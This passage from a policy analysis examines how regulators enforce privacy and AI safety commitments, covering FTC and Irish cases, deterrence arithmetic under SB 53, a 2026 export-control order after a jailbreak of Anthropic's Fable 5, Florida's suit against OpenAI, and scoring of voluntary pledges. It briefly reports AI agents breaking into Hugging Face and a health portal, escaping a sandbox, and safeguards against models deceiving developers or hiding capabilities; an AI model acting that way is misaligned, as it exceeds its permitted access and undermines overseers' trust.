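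The European cases suggest that the AI Office will get the quickest results by demanding things that cost developers little, such as publishing a missing document or running an omitted test. An order to withdraw a leading model would be more like the TikTok case. The developer would claim enormous losses and probably ask a court to suspend the order before the AI Office had shown that the model was dangerous.

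## Why are some duties enforced and others not?

American and European privacy laws are very different, but regulators in both places have tended to act on similar cases. Seven things seem to make action more likely: outsiders can see the breach, the duty is specific, the victims are identifiable, someone brings evidence, the law allows a penalty for a first offence, the authority has enough skilled staff, and the case suits the politics of the time. Nobody can test these factors rigorously, because regulators do not choose cases at random. But some pairs of cases differ mainly in one factor, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters.

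### Breaches that outsiders can see

Google and Twitter were both under FTC orders when they allegedly misused people's data. Outsiders could see Google's cookies, and the company paid a penalty within a year. Twitter's misuse of phone numbers was hidden inside the company, and its penalty came after nine years.

Specter and Sellars, in *The FTC and Independent Reverse Engineering*, tried to establish how the FTC had learned of each alleged violation in 102 privacy and security cases from January 2017 to July 2024. Of the 283 allegations that would have needed some outside investigation, 26.5% came from independent research, mostly by journalists. The share was 8 of 12 for failures to disclose how a company used data, but only 5 of 16 for unfairly poor security, which is harder to observe.

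The dataset covers only cases the FTC brought, so it cannot show how many visible breaches the FTC ignored. The 2018 study of children's apps suggests the agency ignored a great many. Visibility helps a case start but is far from sufficient.

Some AI safety duties are just as visible. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, or a report with its latest model, and researchers can probe the safeguards on a released model. But outsiders cannot check whether the developer ran its tests as described, how it guards its model weights, or what it does with unreleased models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and to reach only "fairly egregious cases".

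### Specific and vague duties

An investigator can often tell whether an app asks for parental consent by opening the app. Deciding whether a company's security was "reasonable" takes an expert and is usually disputed, and the LabMD decision shows that a court may refuse to uphold an order that requires "reasonable" security.

The FTC has brought security cases about as often as consent cases, although one would expect many more consent cases. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined 47 FTC cybersecurity cases from 2002 to 2024, or about two a year, which is close to the rate for COPPA. This is probably because hackers and data leaks expose bad security. The FTC can also avoid the vague question of whether a company's security was good enough by charging the company with making a false claim about it. In Specter and Sellars' data, 37 of the allegations that needed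 investigation concerned false statements about security, and 16 concerned the security itself.

MLex's *FTC privacy enforcement focuses on deception, not unfairness* attributes the agency's preference for deception charges to its balancing test for unfairness, which most privacy cases fail unless the company has also lied or broken a more specific statute. The agency looks for a measurable loss, and its economists in particular doubt that people lose anything measurable when a free service misuses their data.

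Vagueness therefore seems to affect what the FTC charges and whether its order survives an appeal more than whether it opens a case. Even so, AI developers' vaguer promises are likely to be enforced less than promises of "reasonable" security have been. Poor security will probably lead to a breach sooner or later, which the company must usually disclose to its customers, but a developer could neglect its promise of "appropriate" testing for years without any event that prompted an official to look.

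### Victims, complaints and publicity

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened two inquiries into TikTok in the same month, with the same maximum fine. The one into children's accounts took two years, and the one into data transfers to China took three years and seven months. Part of the difference must be due to the difficulty of assessing Chinese law. But the Commission's case about children on Instagram was also much quicker than its cases about LinkedIn's advertising and Google's location tracking.

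Ireland's regulator has the same powers over children's data as over adults', so its faster decisions in children's cases suggest that regulators give children priority even when the law does not require it. American comparisons of this kind are harder to interpret because COPPA gives the FTC stronger powers over children's data.

Evidence of a violation often leads to little enforcement unless it is widely publicized. The FTC announced no investigation after the first press report on Cambridge Analytica, but it did after a second round of reports about much the same conduct, because that round caused a scandal. Angela Campbell, who repeatedly complained to the FTC about children's privacy, said it usually did not even send a closing letter, according to The Boston Pilot's *It's easier to spot flaws in COPPA provisions than to strengthen law*.

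The FTC received more than 3.3 million complaints in 2021, too many to read with much care (Diamantis and Nithyanand 2023, *Introduction*). The complaints go into a database called Consumer Sentinel, which regulators search for targets. According to JD Supra, the agency also uses it to produce "Top Violator" and "Surge" reports. This system picks out companies that annoy many people at once. If an AI developer skipped a test for biological risks, the most likely complainant would be an employee, because customers would not know and the people in danger might never have heard of the company.

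### Penalties, staff and politics

Facebook paid nothing in its first FTC privacy settlement, which was over deception, while Google paid $170 million in YouTube's first settlement under COPPA. The power to penalise changes how much companies pay, but it does not seem to produce more cases. Companies paid nothing in most of the FTC's early privacy cases, according to Solove and Hartzog, quoted in a 2017 guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and COPPA cases were much rarer than those. A first successful case under SB 53 would at least cost the developer money.

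A shortage of staff is the usual explanation for weak enforcement, and it is a strong one. In 2023 the FTC had about 1,200 people and a budget of $430 million for both consumer protection and competition. Diamantis and Nithyanand counted 44 consumer protection initiatives in the FTC's budget request, only four of them about data privacy. Google's advertising revenue was about 520 times the agency's budget.

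Staff numbers explain less when one compares agencies. The FTC finished roughly two COPPA cases a year with the equivalent of about ten employees, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission, with 295 staff, finished four large-scale inquiries in 2025. The Irish cases were harder, and the Commission must also handle thousands of individual complaints that the FTC could leave unanswered. An agency that can choose its cases may do more with fewer people. State attorneys general have that freedom, but Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* notes that California's attorney general must weigh AI against hundreds of other priorities. Attorneys general will also need staff who can judge whether a test for biological or cyber risks was serious.

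Agencies with similar powers use them very differently. Cox, Widman and Totten (2018), in *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, studied all 798 cases about unfair or deceptive practices that federal and state consumer protection authorities resolved in 2014. They sorted the states into seven strategies, ranging from "non-enforcers" to "heavies". The study doesn't explain what causes these differences, but every state has a broadly similar law, so the wording of the statutes probably isn't the main cause. California, New York and Illinois could likewise enforce their nearly identical AI acts to very different degrees.

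Politics is probably one of the causes. Solow-Niederman (2023) argues in *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement* that the FTC already has the legal authority to curb commercial surveillance. If so, something other than the law explains why it has not used that authority more fully. The Overton window is the range of policies that people consider acceptable at a given time. AdExchanger reported that Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that privacy is hard to define and that the agency has tools it can use while "staying in our lane". Yet the FTC has kept bringing children's privacy cases, including those against Disney and Apitor. Almost any FTC leadership would see protecting children's privacy as part of the agency's job, but support for a general theory of data harm depends more on who is in charge.

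AI safety is somewhere in between. ARI notes that New York's original bill passed with support from both parties, but voters do not yet punish an attorney general for ignoring a developer's safety framework.

### When does a penalty deter?

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it would gain. Let *p* be the probability that a breach leads to a sanction, *F* the penalty, and *G* the gain from the breach. The penalty deters when

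*p* × *F* > *G*

COPPA enforcement provides a rough figure for *p*. Over five years the FTC had 80 formal investigations open and announced 11 cases, or about 14%. At that probability, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation has an expected cost of about $140,000 (0.1375 × $1 million), so it would deter only breaches worth less than that to the developer.

That is very little for a frontier developer. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $190 million a week. If skipping a test let it release a model a week earlier and raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would gain $1.9 million. The maximum penalty for a single violation would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught.

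The 14% figure is crude. Many of the 80 investigations were still active when the count ended, so the final share that led to sanctions may be higher. But the figure overstates how often breaches are sanctioned, because it leaves out those the FTC never investigated. Over five years, the FTC brought about one case for every 290 apps that the 2018 study found potentially in violation, although some developers had dozens of apps and the cases also covered other kinds of company.

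The calculation also leaves out the other effects of a sanction, such as legal fees, lost customers and years of supervision. These can be large. TikTok, for example, offered to pay an extra $100 million if a court would end the order against it. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses the EU's maximum fine instead of California's.

| Assumption | Probability of a sanction | Cost of a sanction | Deters gains below about |
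|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14% | $1 million | $140,000 |
| Half of investigations end in a sanction | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| The authority investigates only one breach in ten | 1.4% | $1 million | $14,000 |
| The company pays seven years later, discounted at 10% a year | 14% | $0.5 million in today's money | $70,000 |
| The order and bad publicity cost another $100 million | 14% | $101 million | $14 million |
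| A court counts one violation for each day of a year | 14% | $365 million | $50 million |
| EU maximum for a company with €10 billion turnover | 14% | €300 million | €41 million |

Raising the probability from 14% to certainty would multiply the deterrent effect by about seven, while counting violations by the day would multiply it by 365. Deterrence therefore depends a good deal on how a court counts violations, and on how much customers and investors care about a finding against a developer.

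The formula assumes that a company knows it is breaking the law and has weighed the risk. This was often untrue of children's app developers. In a survey Egelman cites, 80% of app developers said they were familiar with COPPA, but follow-up research found that apparent violations occurred largely because developers misunderstood their duties or wrongly believed that someone else was checking their apps. Frontier AI developers have lawyers and are less likely to misread the law. But one team in a large company can still publish a description of a test that another team never finished, and the prospect of a penalty helps prevent this only if it leads managers to check.

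### Why do some companies comply anyway?

Some American companies spent a great deal on privacy in the years when a first deception usually brought no financial penalty, so expected penalties can't have been all that mattered. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders, and asked what motivated their companies.

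Privacy officers said they were less concerned about specific privacy statutes than about the FTC's broad and changing idea of what was unfair or deceptive, because a company could follow every written rule and still be accused of betraying its customers' expectations. Advocacy groups could take complaints to the agency, and state data breach laws had turned lapses nobody would have noticed into news stories. Senior managers could not tell what would cause trouble next, so they gave their privacy officers money and authority. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and another 300 carrying out its policies in other departments (Bamberger and Mulligan 2013, *Privacy in Europe*).

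They later did more than 100 interviews in five countries. They told Solove that the strongest programmes were at leading American and German companies, while French and Spanish companies tended to treat privacy as a box-ticking exercise. In France, regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, so companies' own privacy officers had little influence.

This suggests that specific rules are not always better. A vague standard is harder to enforce in court, but it seems to have made some companies try harder because they could not be sure what was enough. The two findings are compatible if they apply to different companies. Uncertainty worries companies that value their reputation, while other companies can use it as an extra argument in court.

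The interviews are weaker evidence about companies in general. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leaders and did not claim that their findings applied to other firms. They relied heavily on interviewees' accounts of their own programmes, though they also reviewed internal documents. Spending on privacy also did not reliably prevent violations. Most of the interviews took place between 2008 and 2012, and in the last two of those years Google and Facebook accepted FTC orders and allegedly broke them within months.

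Like the companies in these interviews, frontier developers are large and prominent, and want corporate customers to trust them. But the privacy officers were worried partly about having to tell the public about data breaches. AI developers report incidents to state offices in confidence, so a lapse is much less likely to reach the newspapers.

### How AI safety differs from privacy

Some breaches should be very easy to catch because there are so few frontier developers. Stanford Law School expects SB 53 to apply in practice to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. One lawyer could read everything that five companies publish under the act, and would notice a missing report at once. The chance of detecting a failure to publish is therefore close to 100%, and the rates from the app study don't apply. Having so few companies helps much less with duties they carry out in private.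 It also means fewer cases, so courts will take longer to settle what the law requires.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. A regulator can order a company to delete data or refund customers, but it cannot retrieve model weights once thieves have copied them. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is too small to rely on after a disaster, since the act treats $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. To prevent a disaster, an authority has to act when a developer skips a precaution, before anything goes wrong. At that point the breach has no victims and no publicity, and the evidence is in the company's own files.

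The state laws also do little about an immediate danger. As ARI points out, a developer that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, unless it promised to do so in its own framework. Governments that want a dangerous model withdrawn quickly will look for other powers, and the US government used one in June 2026.

### The export controls on Anthropic

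On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), no government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

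Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

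The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

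The government eased the controls on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest less than three weeks after the original order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

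Italy's privacy regulator was the only one to act nearly as fast, with its emergency order against ChatGPT. The Commerce Department's action also cost Anthropic far more than anything in SB 53 would. The company lost its best products for over two weeks, just after it had filed for a stock market listing and soon after a funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

The legal basis was less solid. Rozenshtein found it plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an "export", and noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. Politics may also have played a part. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

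Other developers seemed to take notice. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not launch the model broadly until the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but "de facto licensing" is a fair description of the result.

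The Commerce Department's order was binding, but it did not enforce a safety commitment. The government publicly based its case on the jailbreak, and Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that its safeguards would not be perfect. A developer cannot protect itself from this kind of action by keeping its promises, so the threat gives it little extra reason to keep them. The threat may even give developers a reason to publish less about what their models can do. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". If developers published less, attorneys general would have fewer specific statements to hold them to.

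## What have consumer protection regulators done about AI products?

Consumer protection officials have mostly used the same general laws against AI companies that they already used against misleading privacy policies. The FTC's first AI cases concerned advertising, and none of the main ones targeted a frontier developer. Regulators then turned to chatbots that children use, and in June 2026 Florida brought a much broader case against OpenAI.

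### False claims about what a product can do

In three of four settlements, the FTC alleged that companies had overstated what their products could do. The fourth, with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, was mainly about unfairness.

| Company and product | Claim or conduct | FTC's main evidence | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners (2024) | Said its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | Scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student, and flagged laptops and water bottles | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
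| DoNotPay, "robot lawyer" subscription (2024) | Said its service could do a human lawyer's work | The company had never tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000; notice to past subscribers; ban on such claims without evidence |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (2025) | Said the detector was 98% accurate | It was right 53% of the time on general text | Ban on unsupported claims; notice to customers; no payment |
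| Rite Aid, facial recognition in shops (2023) | Used the system without reasonable precautions against falsely identifying shoplifters | Thousands of false matches; no accuracy test before use | Five-year ban; deletion of photographs and of algorithms built from them |

Workado's detector was right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The lawyer DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that Workado had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing but advertised it as suitable for ordinary users.

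Under the FTC's *substantiation* doctrine, a company that makes a factual claim about a product must already have a reasonable basis for it. An untested claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true, so the FTC did not have to prove that DoNotPay's legal documents were bad. If an AI developer advertises that its model resists attempts to extract weapons instructions, the FTC can demand the evidence, and a lack of evidence is itself a violation.

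Regulators have already applied similar reasoning to claims about safeguards. The FTC's list of its AI work up to January 2025 includes a case against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. The FTC alleged that NGL had falsely claimed its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying, and the settlement banned the company from offering such apps to anyone under 18. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Pieces made the claim to hospitals rather than patients, which supports the view that consumer protection law can also cover a developer's statements to business customers.

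Of the cases about AI products, the one against Rite Aid comes closest to enforcing a duty to test. From 2012 to 2020 the chain used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused people whom the system had wrongly matched. A single person's photograph triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. The FTC objected, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had relied on poor photographs and had not tracked false matches.

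Rite Aid had not promised to run these tests. The FTC could therefore argue that releasing an untested AI model is unfair, even if the developer has published no safety framework. But a skipped safety test may have no identifiable victims, whereas Rite Aid's failures did, including an 11-year-old girl whom staff searched.

### Why did the FTC cancel the Rytr order?

Rytr sold an AI writing service with a tool for generating customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had used it to produce many detailed reviews that were probably false. It accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others, and of unfairly offering a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, warned of "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle" in his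 dissent.

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, about a year after making it final, concluding that the original complaint did not describe a violation of the law. According to DiResta, the commissioners noted that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, or that it knew or had reason to know that customers would use the tool illegally.

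The FTC brought the Workado case under Ferguson and has continued to pursue companies that lie about AI products. DiResta describes settlements with a media conglomerate and two marketing firms that claimed to target ads using conversations overheard by people's phones. The service actually resold email lists from data brokers. The conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, accepted an $18 million judgment over claims about how much its customers would earn.

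The FTC therefore seems able to bring a case over a false statement about an AI product under either party's leadership, but a case based on what customers might do with the product is much more vulnerable to a change of chairman. This makes the FTC less likely to enforce safeguards against misuse, since most of the feared misuse of frontier models would also be by customers. A developer may be easier to pursue than Rytr if its own tests showed that its model could help with an attack, because it would have known about the danger. But the current FTC would probably still prefer a case about what the developer had told the public.

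How easily an order could be ended also depended on who issued it. The FTC's commissioners could cancel Rytr's order themselves because it was administrative, whereas a court had issued TikTok's 2019 order, so a judge could refuse to end it. If an AI developer settles a safety case with the FTC, a court order would be more likely than an administrative one to remain in force after the next election.

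### Children and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as friends, partners or confidants. People can also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. Several families have sued chatbot developers after a child's suicide. Italy's privacy regulator took emergency action against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, and American regulators acted later.

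In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks to young users. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, how they made money from conversations and what they told parents.

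The FTC issued these demands under Section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar demands to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff didn't publish their report until September 2024. But the companies must answer, so the FTC can learn about safety testing that outsiders can't see, and it can open an investigation if the answers raise concerns.

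States have also passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that run them to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of the procedure. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

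Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Enforcement therefore does not depend on the attorney general's priorities, as it does under SB 53, but it still requires an injured person who is willing to sue. New York's daily penalty avoids SB 53's uncertainty over how to count violations, and a year of non-compliance could cost a company up to about $5.5 million.

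State officials have also used their general consumer laws. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots endangered children. These cases came before any about catastrophic risk because the victims are children and their families often have evidence in the form of chatbot transcripts. Private lawsuits put those transcripts on the public record, where attorneys general can use them.

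### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida relied on several of those private lawsuits when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims. Four are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the rest include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

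The claim of deception covers several kinds of statement:

- **Safety.** OpenAI said that safety was "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida alleges that the company knew the chatbot often gave false or dangerous information.
- **Ability.** Advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a large farm, repair cars and manage people's health, and Altman compared it to a team of experts with doctorates. Florida says the advertisements did not mention that it makes mistakes.
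- **Human qualities.** ChatGPT refers to itself as "I" and uses emotional language, which Florida says misrepresents a machine as having human characteristics.
- **Testing.** OpenAI allegedly gave the public a false impression that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing.

The statement about teenagers is probably the strongest of these. It is fairly specific and addressed to parents, and Florida alleges that people relied on it when deciding whether to use the product. OpenAI will presumably argue that its statements about a safety mission are puffery. It can also point to the on-screen warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, though Florida could reply that a small warning does not correct an advertisement's overall impression.

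The allegation about testing is the most relevant to AI safety commitments. Florida says that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and spent one week on an evaluation that should have taken months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. According to the complaint, OpenAI's safety framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and employees were dismayed that the company treated it as an afterthought.

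Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, but provided only 1% to 2%, mostly on its oldest machines. The promise is unusually measurable, but Florida includes it in its account of Altman's management and does not list it separately among the deceptive statements. That may be because few customers would have chosen a chatbot because of it.

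Much of this evidence comes from journalism and former employees. The complaint cites news reports for its claims about testing and computing power, and it does not quote any statement to customers about how long OpenAI had tested GPT-4o. If the case reaches discovery, Florida could request the test records and compare them with OpenAI's public statements. No American regulator has yet done this in court with a frontier developer.

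Florida wants damages, a permanent ban on the alleged practices, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The $10,000 is a hundredth of the maximum in SB 53, California's specialised AI law, but a court may find far more violations under a consumer law that covers a mass-market product. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A court would be unlikely to go that far, but the possibility gives Florida more bargaining power than California has under SB 53.

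The two sides spent the first three months arguing about which court should hear the case. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. It cites COPPA only to show that collecting children's data without parental consent is unfair under state law, and it says tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13. OpenAI still fought to keep the case away from a state jury, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

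On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar children in Florida from using ChatGPT. It would also restrict data collection from children under 13, claims about safety and accuracy, the chatbot's use of first-person language and techniques for prolonging conversations. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier argued OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology. He also noted in the motion that the company's leaders had publicly asked governments to restrain them.

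The request to halt development goes well beyond the original complaint, which was about a chatbot and how OpenAI marketed it. The motion cites newer incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained access to an Australian health statistics portal. A judge may doubt that a case about misleading Florida consumers justifies stopping research in California. The judge would also have to spell out what OpenAI must do, because "independent safety guardrails" is vague.

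The request about children's data is much more likely to succeed, because the complaint sets out specific steps, such as written notice to parents and verifiable consent, and because the request resembles what companies have accepted in COPPA settlements for 25 years. The motion appears to have been undecided in early December 2026, six months after Florida sued. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

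Three of the lawyers who signed Florida's complaint work for Keller Postman, a private firm. Other states that lack the staff to take on a large AI developer could also use private lawyers, though a private firm may be more interested in cases with large potential damages than in cases about a missing safety report.

### Could the FTC treat a safety measure as deception?

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. An executive order of December 2025 had directed the agency to explain how the federal ban on deception applies when developers change their models' outputs because of state laws. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains the FTC's reasoning.

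The FTC reasons that AI companies present their products, openly or by implication, as trying to give accurate, objective and useful answers, and that customers reasonably expect this. A company may therefore deceive customers if it deliberately designs its model to pursue another goal, such as advancing an ideology or avoiding legal liability, without telling them. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable when their customers' use of AI has discriminatory results. If a developer responds by changing its model's answers without adequate disclosure, the FTC says that could be deceptive.

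This theory does not cover ordinary mistakes, because the company did not intend them. A company can also protect itself by disclosing what it has done prominently enough to change what customers expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough. The FTC adds that federal law may override a state law that requires deceptive conduct.

The first part of this argument is a fairly normal use of deception law. If a company sells a model as neutral and secretly trains it to favour an advertiser, customers have good reason to complain. The argument is harder to defend when people disagree about what is accurate. A developer might change a hiring tool because its predictions were unfair to some applicants, and consider the new version more accurate. Deciding which version is "ideological" would involve the FTC in political arguments about what a model should say, and developers would probably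 challenge that on free speech grounds.

The FTC's claim about overriding state law is also hard to reconcile with its own solution. If prominent disclosure prevents deception, a developer can comply with both Colorado's law and federal law by telling customers about the change. The two laws would conflict only if a state prohibited the disclosure or made it impossible. A policy statement is not a law, so a court would have to decide whether the FTC was right. The statement could still be influential, since the FTC's definition of deception comes from a policy statement too.

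Many safety measures steer a model away from what the user asked for. A model that openly refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't mislead the user. But a developer who worries that refusals help attackers learn where the limits are might instead have the model give a vaguer or subtly incomplete answer. A developer might also send suspicious questions to a weaker model without telling the user. Either practice could be deceptive under the FTC's theory.

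SB 53 could bring these measures into the argument about state law, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer committed in its framework to degrading answers about biological weapons, California law would require it to do so. The FTC could object if users did not know about the degradation. The framework would be public, but the agency might argue that few users read such documents and that the warning belonged in the product.

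The same theory could help people who want safer AI. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and prolong conversations because this produced more training data and subscriptions. If users expected honest answers, that design would serve an undisclosed goal of the kind the FTC describes. The current chairman could use the policy against state AI laws, but a future one could use it against chatbots that tell vulnerable people what they want to hear.

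Public comments on the statement closed on 31 July 2026, and it was still a proposal when DiResta described it on 19 August. It already gives developers a reason to be open about their safeguards. A short notice beside the answer, saying that the model limits help with certain dangerous subjects, would remove most of the legal risk without revealing how the safeguard works.

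## What happened when frontier safety commitments were first tested?

The White House collected safety pledges from AI companies in 2023 but set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. For the next two and a half years, academics and campaign groups did most of the checking. State officials became much more active in the summer of 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company.

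### Scoring the voluntary pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the companies had made. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its model misbehave. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

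The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the 17% in the abstract. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies did better where disclosure also helped them sell. All 16 described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

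These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a good deal from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. The researchers were also generous in places. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So 53% could overstate or understate compliance. More important for an enforcer, a careful team read hundreds of documents and found no adequate evidence for almost half of what the companies had promised. That lack of evidence does not prove that the companies broke their promises, and a regulator without the power to demand internal records would have learned no more than the researchers did.

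KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine companies twice a year. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. A promise to pause is probably the most burdensome one a developer can make. But no authority can punish a company for withdrawing a voluntary pledge, and even SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. The law penalises a developer that breaks its framework, so a developer that expects to break a promise has a reason to delete it first.

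### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking the new law.

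*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a disagreement over when OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards. The framework requires them for some models with high cyber abilities, in case the model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project read this as covering any model at the high level, and said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards.

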